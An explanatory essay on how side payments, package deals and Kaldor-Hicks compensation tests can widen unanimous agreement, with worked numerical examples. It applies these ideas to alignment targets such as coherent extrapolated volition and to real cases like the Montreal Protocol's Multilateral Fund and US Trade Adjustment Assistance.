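# Compensation, Side Payments and Package Deals as Ways to Reach Unanimous Agreement

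## Unanimous agreement and two ways to widen it

Under a rule of unanimous agreement, a group may make a change only if every member accepts it. The rule protects each member, because anyone who expects to lose can refuse. It also stops most changes, since nearly every change of any size makes somebody worse off. Groups commonly get around this in two ways. The people who gain can pay the people who lose, which economists call a side payment. Or the group can combine several changes into one package, so that a person who loses on one change gains more on another.

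According to Econlib's *James M. Buchanan*, the economist Knut Wicksell argued in 1896 that taxes and spending can be justified only if they have unanimous approval, so the people who benefit from a programme would have to pay for it. Writers on artificial intelligence have since faced the problem of reaching unanimous agreement on a much larger scale, among all of humanity.

### An AI that acts only where everyone agrees

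Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a goal for an AI far more intelligent than people. The AI would work out what each person would want if they knew more and thought faster, and it would act where these improved wishes agree. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Where different people's improved wishes conflict, the AI would mostly not interfere. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that it "should only act on the coherent parts". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone might object to an AI that turned them into paperclips, while people would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips but not interfere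 with their choice of toppings.

Yudkowsky did not ask for strict unanimity. Agreement in his sense grows with how many people share a wish and how strongly they hold it, so a strong, settled preference of 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one of 60 percent. He also set a lower bar for preventing things than for bringing them about, writing that the AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'"

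Other proposals come closer to giving everyone a veto. Davidad (2023), in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, holds that plans for powerful AI should be "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A stricter proposal would forbid the AI from taking any action that is not a Pareto improvement. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, an essay from an online forum on AI safety, objects that among billions of people somebody will lose from any conceivable action, and from inaction too, so the AI would have no permitted actions.

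The point about inaction depends on the baseline. Doing nothing harms nobody compared with leaving the machine idle, but compared with a world in which nobody built the AI, a person who minds its existence is worse off even while it sits idle. The rest of the objection is harder to answer. If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of losing from some measure, the probability that nobody loses is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of people. That is about 90 percent for ten people, 37 percent for a hundred, and 0.004 percent for a thousand. Real losses are not independent, and a planner would look for measures that spare the unlucky, but those measures would have to avoid harming any of billions of people.

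Political scientists have found something similar in much smaller groups. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) calls the individuals or bodies that must agree to a change in the status quo "veto players". His book *Veto Players* argues that large policy changes become harder as veto players become more numerous or further apart ideologically.

Experience in government supports this. In *The Private Uses of Public Interests*, Stiglitz (1998) describes his years on the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, where he had hoped that economists could at least identify Pareto improvements. He found a few, but many more proposals would have hurt only a small group, as a more efficient legal system might hurt lawyers. Most changes in public policy harm some people to benefit others, and the Pareto principle "remains generally silent" on these, according to the Stanford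 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*. For an economist ranking policies, this leaves the matter open, but an AI that may act only with everyone's agreement is in effect forbidden to make such changes.

### Terms

The *status quo* is what happens if people reach no agreement. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015), a paper on exchanges between people with different moral views, similarly defines the starting point of a trade as "what would happen if they do not trade". The status quo can differ from the present. If a bridge will collapse next year without repairs, the collapse is part of the status quo. A *veto* is a person's power to keep the status quo by refusing a change.

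All gains and losses count from the status quo, and people can disagree about what it is. Stiglitz gives a case. Publicly owned dams in the United States were selling electricity far below the market price. He and his colleagues proposed to let private firms bid for the right to add capacity at the dams and to sell the extra electricity at market prices. Existing customers would keep the amount they already received at the price they already paid, so on paper nobody lost. But a customer who expected the government to expand the dams itself one day, and to sell the extra electricity cheaply as well, was counting from a better starting point, and from there the proposal was a loss. (Stiglitz thought that another worry probably mattered more: the customers feared that the reform would be a first step towards ending the subsidy.)

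The notation *g<sub>i</sub>(a)* means person *i*'s gain from action *a* compared with the status quo, with losses as negative numbers. The *agreed set* contains every action for which *g<sub>i</sub>(a)* ≥ 0 for every person concerned. An action in the agreed set is a Pareto improvement if at least one person's gain is above zero. The status quo always belongs to the agreed set because everyone's gain from it is zero. Deadlock means that the agreed set contains no Pareto improvement.

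Ord graphs this for two people, plotting each option as a point with one person's valuation on the vertical axis and the other's on the horizontal. The agreed set is the quadrant above and to the right of the status quo. Some points outside the quadrant are Pareto optimal, meaning no alternative is better for one person and at least as good for the other. One of the two people will still refuse each of these, because it leaves that person worse off than no deal.

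A *reservation price* is the smallest payment for which a person would accept a given loss. Economists usually call this willingness to accept, and distinguish it from willingness to pay. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis (EPA, 2024) illustrate the difference with a price rise. The sum a consumer would accept to put up with the rise is generally larger than the sum she would pay to prevent it. A person with a veto can hold out for the larger sum.

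A *side payment* is money or goods that someone receives in return for accepting an action. A *package* is a group of actions that people accept or reject together.

### Ann, Ben and Cem

Three people, Ann, Ben and Cem, can carry out project X, project Y, both or neither. Each has a veto, and the figures are in units of money.

| | Ann | Ben | Cem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | +10 | +4 | −6 | +8 |
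| Y alone | −3 | +2 | +8 | +7 |
| X, with Ann paying Cem 7 | +3 | +4 | +1 | +8 |
| X and Y together, no payment | +7 | +6 | +2 | +15 |

Cem vetoes X and Ann vetoes Y, so the agreed set contains only the status quo, even though the three people's combined gains from each project would exceed their combined losses.

A side payment can make X acceptable to everyone. Cem's reservation price for X is 6, and X is worth 10 to Ann, so any payment from Ann to Cem between 6 and 10 leaves neither of them worse off. With a payment of 7, all three gain. The total stays at 8, but part of it moves to Cem, who would otherwise lose. The same works for Y if Cem pays Ann between 3 and 8.

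The general condition is simple. Let each person *i* receive a transfer *t<sub>i</sub>*, negative for those who pay, with all the transfers adding up to zero. Some set of transfers makes *g<sub>i</sub>(a)* + *t<sub>i</sub>* ≥ 0 for everyone exactly when the gains and losses from the action add up to zero or more. How the losses fall across the group then no longer matters, only whether the winners gain enough to cover them. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock reached this result in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Without compensation, they wrote, "little or no action could be taken" under a unanimity rule, because harms and benefits rarely reach everyone alike. With it, asking whether everyone agrees and asking whether the winners can compensate the losers become the same test, provided that compensation means the payment that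 actually secures agreement. (The Kaldor-Hicks test, which many economists use, requires only that the winners could pay.)

With the package, all three agree without any payment. Ann accepts a loss of 3 on Y because she gains 10 on X, and Cem accepts a loss of 6 on X because he gains 8 on Y. In effect, Ann compensates Cem with Y instead of money. This is better for her because Y gives him 8 while she loses only 3, whereas giving him 8 in money would take 8 from her. In this example, all three do better from the package than from X with a payment of 7. That result depends on the loser from each project gaining from the other, and on each project's effects staying the same when the other goes ahead.

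Negotiators can also combine the two methods. If Y were worth only 5 to Cem, the package would leave him with −1 and he would veto it. Ann, who gains 7, could win his agreement by paying him 2.

### Who pays

In the example, Ann, who wants the project, provides the money. Whether someone counts as a winner depends on the status quo, not on fault. Buchanan and Tullock discuss a factory whose smoke harms the people living nearby. The status quo is a smoking chimney, and the proposed change is a device that cleans the smoke. The residents would gain from the device and the owners would bear its cost, so the scheme everyone could accept is a tax on the residents that pays for it. If no such scheme could win everyone's assent, even leaving out the costs of organising it, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that the harm to the residents is "only apparent and not real".

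That conclusion does not follow, because residents with little money may suffer badly from the smoke and still be unable to pay the factory to stop. They have to pay only because the starting point allows the factory to emit smoke.

Requiring the winners to pay compensation blocks any project whose losses exceed its gains, because nobody will pay more for a project than it is worth to them. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015) makes the related point that when someone must make side payments to others who hold a veto, the effects on those others become part of the cost of acting. Wicksell's rule for taxes rests on the same idea.

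A rich third party can further widen the set of projects that everyone accepts, but unanimous agreement then no longer shows that a project is worth doing. Suppose project Z gives Ann +2, Ben +1 and Cem −6. Ann and Ben can offer Cem at most 3, but he needs 6, so Z fails. If an outsider gives Cem 7, the three end up with 2, 1 and 1, and all of them accept, even though Z still does 6 units of harm for 3 units of benefit. Their agreement does not show that Z was worth doing unless the outsider also valued Z at 7 or more, which would make him a fourth winner. If he raised the money from taxpayers, they are also among the people concerned, and a strict unanimity rule would give each of them a veto.

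A very wealthy AI would be a third party of this kind. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) expects advanced AI to make resources so abundant that almost everyone could be much better off.

### What the example assumes

The deals between Ann, Ben and Cem go through because the example assumes five things, which the sections that follow remove in turn.

- People can measure their gains and losses in money. The EPA concedes that this can be very difficult or even impossible, for instance with the loss of a species. And where the measurement works, the totals in the table still show nothing about which of the three needs the money most.
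- Everyone reports truthfully. If Cem knows that X is worth 10 to Ann, he can claim that it costs him 9 and ask for 9.5. Ann would still gain by paying.
- Everyone keeps their promises. If the three carry out X before Y, Ann does best to take her 10 and then veto Y, which leaves Cem with −6.
- Everything has a price. The figure −6 means that some sum of money would make up for what X does to Cem. If X would flood his parents' graves, there may be no such sum.
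- Nobody is under pressure. Cem can refuse X and keep the status quo. If Ann could threaten to do him 10 units of harm unless he agreed, he would accept X without any payment, and his consent would no longer be a sign that X was good for him.

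## The Kaldor-Hicks test and compensation that is never paid

Cem accepts project X, which costs him 6, if Ann pays him 7. If she pays him nothing, X still passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, because she and Ben together gain 14, enough to compensate him. Cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to choose between policies, rests on the same idea. It typically does not require that the losers receive anything, as DeMartino points out in *Harming Irreparably*.

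### Judging policies without comparing people

The test came out of a dispute over what economists could claim to know. Calling a policy good overall when it hurts some people seems to require weighing one person's satisfaction against another's, and economists had no agreed way to do that. The standard example was Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that one could call the repeal a gain for the community only by treating everyone affected as equal in some sense.

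Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that it was enough to show that the people who gained could fully compensate the landowners and still be better off, so nobody had to compare the landowners with the bread buyers. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, quotes his view that whether the gainers should actually pay was "a political question on which the economist, qua economist, could hardly pronounce" an opinion.

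Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, took up the idea later that year. He compared adding up satisfactions to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. An economist could average the readings, but every average needs weights, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer one set to another. Looking only for reforms that hurt nobody would not work either, because almost any reform changes prices, which hurts either buyers or sellers. He therefore proposed approving any reform whose winners could compensate the losers and still be better off.

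Hicks regretted that past reforms had gone ahead without compensation and left "a roll of victims". He advised economists to consider every reform together with a way to compensate the people it hurts, though he did not think the winners should always pay.

### The winners' test and the losers' test

Economists now distinguish two versions of the Kaldor-Hicks test, and *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics* (Glick and Lozada, 2021) presents both. In the winners' test, named after Kaldor, a policy passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. In the losers' test, a policy fails if the losers could pay the winners to give it up and still be better off than under the policy. Economists attach Hicks's name to the losers' test, although his 1939 paper contains only the winners' test.

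The two tests agree on project X, at least if Cem would pay as much to prevent a loss as he would accept for bearing it. Ann and Ben could pay Cem up to 14, and he needs only 6. Cem could offer at most 6 to stop the project, and Ann and Ben would want 14. The tests can disagree when a policy changes which goods exist, because the winners would pay out of the goods available after the policy and the losers out of the goods available before it.

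### A plan and its reversal can both pass

Suppose Ann and Cem live in a valley where the land can either grow grain or feed cows. Cem owns the grain fields but prefers cheese, and Ann owns the cows but prefers bread. To Ann, a loaf is worth two cheeses, so her score is 2 for each loaf and 1 for each cheese. Cem's score is 2 for each cheese and 1 for each loaf. Each score only ranks that person's own options and is not compared with the other person's score.

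| | Ann has | Ann's score | Cem has | Cem's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread plan | 5 loaves | 10 | 15 loaves, 10 cheeses | 35 |
| Cheese plan | 10 loaves, 15 cheeses | 35 | 5 cheeses | 10 |
| Cheese plan, if Ann gave Cem 15 cheeses | 10 loaves | 20 | 20 cheeses | 40 |
| Bread plan, if Cem gave Ann 15 loaves | 20 loaves | 40 | 10 cheeses | 20 |

A move from the bread plan to the cheese plan helps Ann and hurts Cem. Ann could give Cem her 15 cheeses, which would leave them with 20 and 40, and both would be better off than under the bread plan. The cheese plan therefore passes the winners' test. But once the valley has adopted the cheese plan, a move back helps Cem and hurts Ann. Cem could give Ann 15 loaves, which would leave them with 40 and 20, and both would be better off than under the cheese plan. So the bread plan also passes the test.

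This happens because each plan makes one person rich while producing more of the food that the other person prefers. Ann and Cem have not overlooked a trade, since within each plan no exchange between them would help both. A gift from the rich person would do a lot of good, and the plan passes the test because such a gift is possible, even though nobody makes it.

Tibor Scitovsky discovered such reversals in 1941 and called them an "absurd result". The blog post *Welfare economics*, on Interfluidity, gives a similar example with wine and bourbon, and jokes that a zoning authority could rezone the same land back and forth forever and count an efficiency gain each time.

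### Stricter versions

Scitovsky's remedy was a double test: a policy must pass the winners' test, and a return to the old state must fail it. Lozada (2021) proves that the return fails exactly when the policy passes the losers' test, so the double test requires a policy to pass both the winners' and the losers' tests. Neither the bread plan nor the cheese plan passes the double test against the other, so the valley can't use it to choose between them.

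W. M. Gorman later found that the double test can still rank options in a cycle when there are three or more of them. Suppose each of three plans allows only one transfer between Ann and Cem, and each person's scores again rank only their own outcomes.

| | Ann and Cem without the transfer | Ann and Cem with the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2 and 6 | 7 and 3 |
| Plan B | 4 and 4 | 3 and 7 |
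| Plan C | 6 and 2 | 5 and 5 |

Without a transfer, plan A gives the two people scores of 2 and 6. Plan B with a transfer could give them 3 and 7, which is better for both. Neither version of A would be better for both than the 4 and 4 that B gives without one, so B passes the double test against A. In the same way, C passes against B, since 5 and 5 beats 4 and 4. But A passes against C, since 7 and 3 beats 6 and 2. A planner who followed the double test would replace A with B, B with C and C with A.

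Paul Samuelson proposed a stricter requirement in 1950. One plan is better than another only if, for every way of dividing up the goods under the old plan, some division under the new plan is better for everyone. This rules out cycles, but few plans qualify. If Ann owned everything in the valley, she would score 50 under the bread plan and 40 under the cheese plan. If Cem owned everything, he would score 40 under the bread plan and 50 under the cheese plan, so neither plan meets Samuelson's requirement. Choi, who defends the Kaldor-Hicks test in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias*, accepts that the repairs by Scitovsky and Samuelson remove the reversals but leave more pairs of policies unranked.

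According to Interfluidity, if people's tastes can differ in almost any way, economists can rank a project without considering who gets what only if it produces more of some goods and no less of any other. Even such a project can hurt everyone. Suppose Ann has 20 loaves and Cem has 10 cheeses, for scores of 40 and 20. A new plan adds one loaf to the total but gives Ann 3 loaves and all 10 cheeses, and Cem the other 18 loaves. Their scores fall to 16 and 18. The plan still passes the winners' test, because the two could rearrange the goods so that Ann had 21 loaves and Cem 10 cheeses. Lozada proves that any such increase in the total passes this test. The plan also meets Samuelson's requirement. A plan can meet all these criteria and still leave everyone worse off, because the criteria concern what people could do with the goods afterwards.

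### When the money adds up but nobody can pay

In practice, economists apply the test by adding up sums of money. For each winner, they estimate how much that person could give up after the change and still be as well off as before. For each loser, they estimate the sum that would restore the old position. If the winners' total exceeds the losers', they conclude that the winners could compensate the losers, but Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that a larger total does not guarantee this.

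His point also holds in the valley. Suppose the valley produces 10 loaves and 10 cheeses both before and after a reform that changes only who owns them. Before the reform, Ann has 10 loaves and 4 cheeses, for a score of 24, and Cem has 6 cheeses, for a score of 12. Afterwards, Ann has 6 loaves and scores 12, while Cem has 4 loaves and 10 cheeses and scores 24. A loaf now costs 1 coin and a cheese costs 2, which matches what they are worth to Cem, who eats both.

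At these prices Ann could get back to 24 by buying 6 more loaves, so her loss is 6 coins. Cem's food is worth 24 coins, and he could live as well as before on 12, so his gain is 12 coins. The net gain is 6 coins. But Cem cannot compensate Ann and keep any of his gain. She would need 12 loaves, and the valley has only 10, so she would have to take all 10 and 4 cheeses as well. That would leave Cem with 6 cheeses, exactly what he had before the reform. The opposite reform would also show a net gain of 6 coins, at the prices that go with it.

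Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson found in 1990 that this is normal. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law reports that when society moves between two efficient states, the sum of money gains is never negative, and it is generally positive if relative prices change. A positive sum is therefore necessary for compensation to be possible, as Choi puts it, but not sufficient. The sums are reliable if relative prices stay the same. This is roughly true of a new footbridge, but not of a plan to reorganise the world economy, which would change almost every price.

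### People with more money count for more

Even if prices don't change, how much people would pay depends on how much they have. In The Big Questions' *Efficiency Experts* (2010), a rich man called Bill values playing loud music at $10,000, and his neighbour values the sleep she loses at $25. By the usual reckoning, stopping the music would waste $9,975, but that gap mostly reflects Bill's greater wealth. If he has $1 million and she has $2,500, each would give up 1 percent of their wealth to get their way. If she cared enough to give up 10 percent, she could still offer only $250, and even her entire $2,500 would be less than Bill's $10,000.

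The Big Questions draws the sensible lesson that Bill could play his music and pay the neighbour, say, $5,000, and both would prefer that to silence. Used this way, the calculation is a sign that a deal may be possible, but if Bill pays nothing, it shows only that he can afford to pay more than she can.

The payment also helps create the gain that it divides. Chapman, in *Social Consensus and the Value of Efficiency in Economic Analysis of Law*, imagines a woman who is cold and hungry and trades her warm jacket for food from a buyer who is neither. Both gain, even though the jacket does the buyer less good than it did her. If the buyer takes the jacket and gives her no food, it has gone from someone who needs it to someone who does not, and well-being has probably fallen.

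Theft can pass the test for the same reason. Ellerman (2014), in *On a fallacy in the Kaldor-Hicks efficiency-equity analysis*, takes an example from a law textbook in which an apple is worth 50 cents to Mary and a dollar to John. The total rises by 50 cents whether John buys the apple for 75 cents or steals it. Economists therefore treat the movement of the apple as the gain in efficiency and the 75 cents as a mere transfer. Ellerman shows that this depends on measuring in money. Measured in apples, the 75 cents are worth one and a half apples to Mary and three quarters of an apple to John, so the payment increases the total and the apple is the mere transfer. Mary could take John's 75 cents, keep her apple and pass the winners' test, because she could have compensated him with the apple. Each half of the bargain passes separately even though it would be a theft on its own, and both people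 would accept only the two halves together.

Lozada adds that a thief's wealth affects whether the theft passes the test. It passes if the thief could have paid what the owner would want for the object, so the same theft by a poor person fails.

Choi replies to the charge of bias that critics often ignore who pays for a policy. Spending that benefits the rich is hardly biased if the rich also provide the money, and people who want more redistribution can argue for it directly rather than look for bias in each policy. This is a reasonable answer if taxes make up the difference, but it does not help Bill's neighbour unless some of the money reaches her. Other economists would drop the ban on comparing people's well-being that led to the test. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends such comparisons as meaningful and practical. A planner could use them to take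 account of the neighbour's poverty, but she might still lose and would have no veto.

### Does everyone gain in the long run?

The best defence of the test is that, although each policy has losers, nearly everyone should gain from many policies taken together if the losers are different people each time. DeMartino finds versions of this argument in work by several economists, including Mitchell Polinsky and Deirdre McCloskey. McCloskey asks whether one would rather be born into a society that forbids every innovation with a loser and stays at $3 a day, or into one that allows such innovations and reaches $137 a day.

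Suppose each policy gives 3 units to a random half of the population and takes 2 from the other half. After 100 policies, the average person is 50 units ahead, and only about 2 percent of people have lost overall. After 400 policies, about one person in 40,000 has lost overall. In a world of eight billion people, that is still some 200,000 losers, so the defence comes close to satisfying a unanimity rule but never quite does.

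The argument that people come out ahead over many policies depends heavily on the losses being random. If half the population wins 70 percent of the time and the other half 30 percent, people in the unlucky half lose 0.5 units per policy on average and are about 50 units behind after 100 policies, even though every policy passed the test. DeMartino argues that something like this happened in the United States, where investors and people on high incomes gained from successive rounds of trade liberalisation, as well as from financial deregulation and tax changes, while workers who lost their jobs to trade generally did not find new ones that paid as well. Rising inequality has other causes too, but a displaced worker is less likely than an investor to gain from the next round.

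The test can make losses persist, because people who lose money can offer less the next time, and their interests then count for less in economists' sums. In 1946 the economist Radomysler worried that constant use of the test might make the poor poorer, and Lozada (2024), in *A Neoclassical Theory of Use Value and its application to Social Decision-Making*, finds that the winners' test can impoverish a person. Ian Little proposed in 1950 that a policy also be required to produce a satisfactory distribution, which brings back the judgement that Kaldor had hoped to leave to politicians.

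Some losses are also too large for later gains to offset. Polinsky assumed that no loss or run of losses would bankrupt anyone. But unemployment can damage a person's health, confidence and family as well as their income, and DeMartino doubts that lower prices make up for this. He also gives the case of a father whose child dies because deregulation has raised the price of a medicine. No later policy compensates the father, and the child does not live to benefit from one.

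Chapman shows that a series of approved changes can even leave everyone worse off. Ann and Ben sign a contract that takes business away from Cem. Ann then signs one with Cem at Ben's expense, and Ben and Cem sign one at Ann's expense. Suppose each person ranks the four stages, including the starting point, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Ann's ranks could be 2, 3, 4 and 1, Ben's 3, 4, 1 and 2, and Cem's 4, 1, 2 and 3, so all three would end one rank below where they started. This could not happen if each stage had a fixed money value for each person, because changes that each produce a net gain cannot add up to a loss for everyone. It can happen when the amounts people would pay change along the way, as they do when people become richer or poorer.

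McCloskey's question also leaves out a third kind of society, which allows innovations and compensates the people they hurt. She mentions that a safety net like Norway's could be added, which would partly compensate them.

### Could pay and did pay

Chapman describes a factory that wants to pollute a stream. The people downstream have a right to clean water, but they would happily drink bottled water if the factory paid for it. There are too many of them to bargain with, so a court lets the factory pollute, and they buy the bottles themselves. The factory runs and people drink bottled water, as they would have under a contract. Chapman writes that "One has only to ask the downstream users!" to find out whether the two outcomes are equally good, implying that they would say no because they now pay for the water.

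Some supporters of the test accept that it does not require consent. Stringham (2001), in *Kaldor–Hicks Efficiency and the Problem of Central Planning*, quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner as calling voluntariness "too restrictive a condition". Acting without consent may be defensible for a court or a parliament that has to decide one way or the other, but not under a rule of unanimous agreement, whose purpose is to let Cem refuse. An AI that carried out project X because Ann could have paid him would be overriding his objection, even if its calculations were accurate.

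X may also pass the test even though no deal is possible. If collecting Ann's money and delivering it to Cem would cost 9, he can't be compensated out of a total gain of 8, although X still passes the test in its usual form. Hicks insisted that economists should count such costs before they approve a reform. The figure of 6 for Cem's loss is also only an estimate. Stringham observes that prices record exchanges people have agreed to, whereas the Kaldor-Hicks test concerns exchanges that never took place. If the AI arranges for Ann to offer Cem 7 and he refuses, it learns that the estimate may be too low, which it might never discover if it went ahead without an offer.

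## Paying the people who lose

Kaldor left it to politicians to decide whether the winners should pay. Under a unanimity rule the winners have to pay, because Cem will veto project X until he is confident of getting his money. Someone has to work out who loses and how much, raise the money and pay it to the losers.

Governments have compensated losers on a large scale. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Developing countries stood to lose cheap refrigerants just as they were starting to use more of them. China and India refused to join unless rich countries paid the extra costs, as *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010) recounts. Rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but consumed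 88 percent of its CFCs, so they had caused most of the damage. They could not repair it alone, however. According to projections at the time, growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would have doubled the 1986 level of CFC production even if all four had kept to the treaty's limits.

In London in June 1990, the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund to cover these costs. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the delegates of India and China then said they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

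### The steps of a compensation scheme

Paying the losers requires identifying them first. Pfluger reports that two thirds of India's users of these chemicals were small or informal businesses scattered across the country, and that the government did not know how to begin identifying them. Households lost too. An Indian article, *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*, warned that people would have to throw away refrigerators that they could no longer recharge. Grants for converting factories do not compensate these households, and the households could not veto the treaty because it needed only the consent of governments. Nobody can yet identify some of the other losers, such as the workers of a firm that will close in ten years.

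The fund pays "incremental costs", the difference between what a country spends to comply and what it would have spent anyway. If a factory must replace a worn-out machine for $1 million, and a machine that works without CFCs costs $1.3 million, the incremental cost is $300,000. If the old machine would have lasted another ten years, the incremental cost is much higher, so the amount depends on what would have happened without the treaty. According to the Indian article, the definition left out many real costs. The article put the net cost of India's programme at about $1.6 billion, while the fund had approved some $24 million over four years and paid out $18 million. The larger figure covers the whole programme and the smaller ones only its first years, but the gap is still very wide. Even an accurate payment of incremental costs leaves a country no better off than before, so omitting any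 cost leaves it worse off. Asking countries for their reservation prices would not solve this, because each has a reason to exaggerate.

Negotiators must also choose the form of the payment. Money lets the losers decide what they need most, but it doesn't help if nobody will sell it to them. India feared depending on substitute chemicals that only foreign companies could make, so it asked for the technology to make them. Many of those companies were reluctant to give up their patents and know-how. One delegation in London wanted the technology for free, while others asked only for fair prices. The amended treaty provided for both money and technology, but governments could deliver the money more easily because private firms owned most of the technology.

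The parties must also agree on who pays. Some delegations in London wanted to divide the bill by the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget, and others by each country's consumption of the chemicals in 1986. The European Economic Community said it could not contribute, so everyone else's share rose slightly. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined, so the larger sum depended on the agreement it was meant to secure. One large donor agreed to pay only if nobody treated the fund as a precedent.

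Compensation is usually paid from taxes, which create losers of their own. In *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, Zerbe and Scott used a simulation to examine the long-run argument for skipping compensation. A tenth of the simulated population pays about 70 percent of the costs through income tax, while the benefits go to people chosen at random. After some 20 projects, about 90 percent of people have a net gain, and the share barely rises after that. Zerbe and Scott attribute this to the burden on high taxpayers, who would need far more than an equal share of the benefits to break even. More projects of the same kind would not gain those taxpayers' agreement.

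Timing matters because people may have to bear a loss before the money arrives. The original treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, which delayed their losses but did not remove them. The fund added money that a factory could spend on converting before its deadline. But the treaty's members set the fund's budget for only three years at a time, and in London one government that had not yet joined pointed out that the first arrangement would end in 1993.

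The amended treaty therefore gave the recipients a partial guarantee. Under Article 5 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987), developing countries' ability to meet their obligations "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and on the transfer of technology. A country that has done all it can, but still cannot comply because the help was inadequate, may notify the other members, who must then decide what to do. Until they meet, they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it. Nobody can force the donors to pay, but donors who don't pay may not get the reductions they wanted.

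### What the fund bought

The Multilateral Fund began with a budget of $160 million for 1991 to 1993. By 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion and the fund had paid out $3.90 billion, according to the fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. It has supported projects in 144 countries, which have completely phased out CFCs and several other chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat puts the worldwide phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5 percent. The ozone layer is recovering slowly. According to the UN's weather agency, the WMO (2026), the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, although its size also varies from year to year with the weather.

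Countries joined to avoid trade restrictions as well as to receive money. Article 4 of the treaty bans members from trading the controlled chemicals with most countries outside it. Pfluger concludes that India ratified because joining was the best way to get the payments and avoid the sanctions. India could still refuse, but it would then face trade restrictions that had not existed before the treaty. Its ratification therefore shows that it preferred membership to exclusion, but does not prove that the money covered its losses.

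The fund now also pays for cutting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), the treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, 41 to 57 percent of the estimate. Of this, $335 million is unspent money carried over. The $360 million in new contributions is nearly a third lower than the $526 million that the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* set for the previous three years. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate, and the unspent money suggests that lack of funds is not all that is delaying projects. Still, the countries that accepted the HFC limits in 2016 could not know what they would receive ten years later.

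### Once the project is built

Suppose Ann promises to pay Cem 7 once project X is finished. She can then pay him and keep 3 of her gain, or break her promise and keep all 10. Cem's veto no longer helps him, because X is already finished. If he foresees this, he vetoes X at the start. If Ann pays him first instead, he can take the 7 and veto X anyway, which leaves him with 7 instead of 1. Economists call this a commitment problem, because both people would gain from the deal but neither can trust the other to go through with it.

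A court can enforce a deal in which Ann pays Cem 7 for his consent. Alternatively, a bank can hold the 7 and release it to Cem when he consents. Both arrangements require someone whom neither Ann nor Cem can overrule.

Without such a person, they can try instalments. Suppose they divide X into ten stages, each worth 1 to Ann and costing Cem 0.6, and Ann pays 0.7 after each stage. If she stops paying, Cem stops the project and has lost at most 0.6 on the unpaid stage. Cheating saves Ann 0.7 but loses her a gain of 0.3 on every later stage, so she does better to pay as long as at least three more stages remain. Because cheating becomes worthwhile near the end, Cem may refuse the last stages. That gives Ann a reason to cheat earlier, and the same reasoning can repeat back to the first stage, so that the deal never starts. Instalments work best when nobody knows which stage will be the last.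 They don't work when the whole loss comes at once, as when a dam floods a valley on the day it closes.

The ozone treaty works partly by instalments. Most developing countries had to freeze their use of HFCs in 2024 and must cut it by 10 percent in 2029 and by 80 percent in 2045. For the next two decades, donors will still be waiting for further cuts.

### American workers and imports

Workers in the United States had less bargaining power. In 1962 President Kennedy asked Congress for the power to cut tariffs, and the law that granted it also created Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports. The main union federation supported the law partly because of this programme. For the next seven years the government approved no groups of workers, because the law required them to prove that a tariff cut was the major cause of their losses.

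Congress relaxed the rules in 1974. It expanded or renewed the programme in 2002, 2011 and 2015, each time alongside trade legislation that needed votes. In 2022, with no big trade bill pending, it let the programme lapse for new applicants. As the commitment problem would lead one to expect, the losers and their allies received something whenever their votes mattered for the next deal.

The sums were also tiny compared with the losses. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, in *The China Syndrome* (2013), compared areas of the United States that faced more and less competition from Chinese imports. For each additional $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, households' yearly earnings fell by about $549 per working-age adult. Payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance rose by about 23 cents per resident. All government benefits together, including disability payments and medical care,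 rose by $58 per resident, so most of the loss remained. Cheaper goods offset some of it, but people in areas that lost no jobs got those too.

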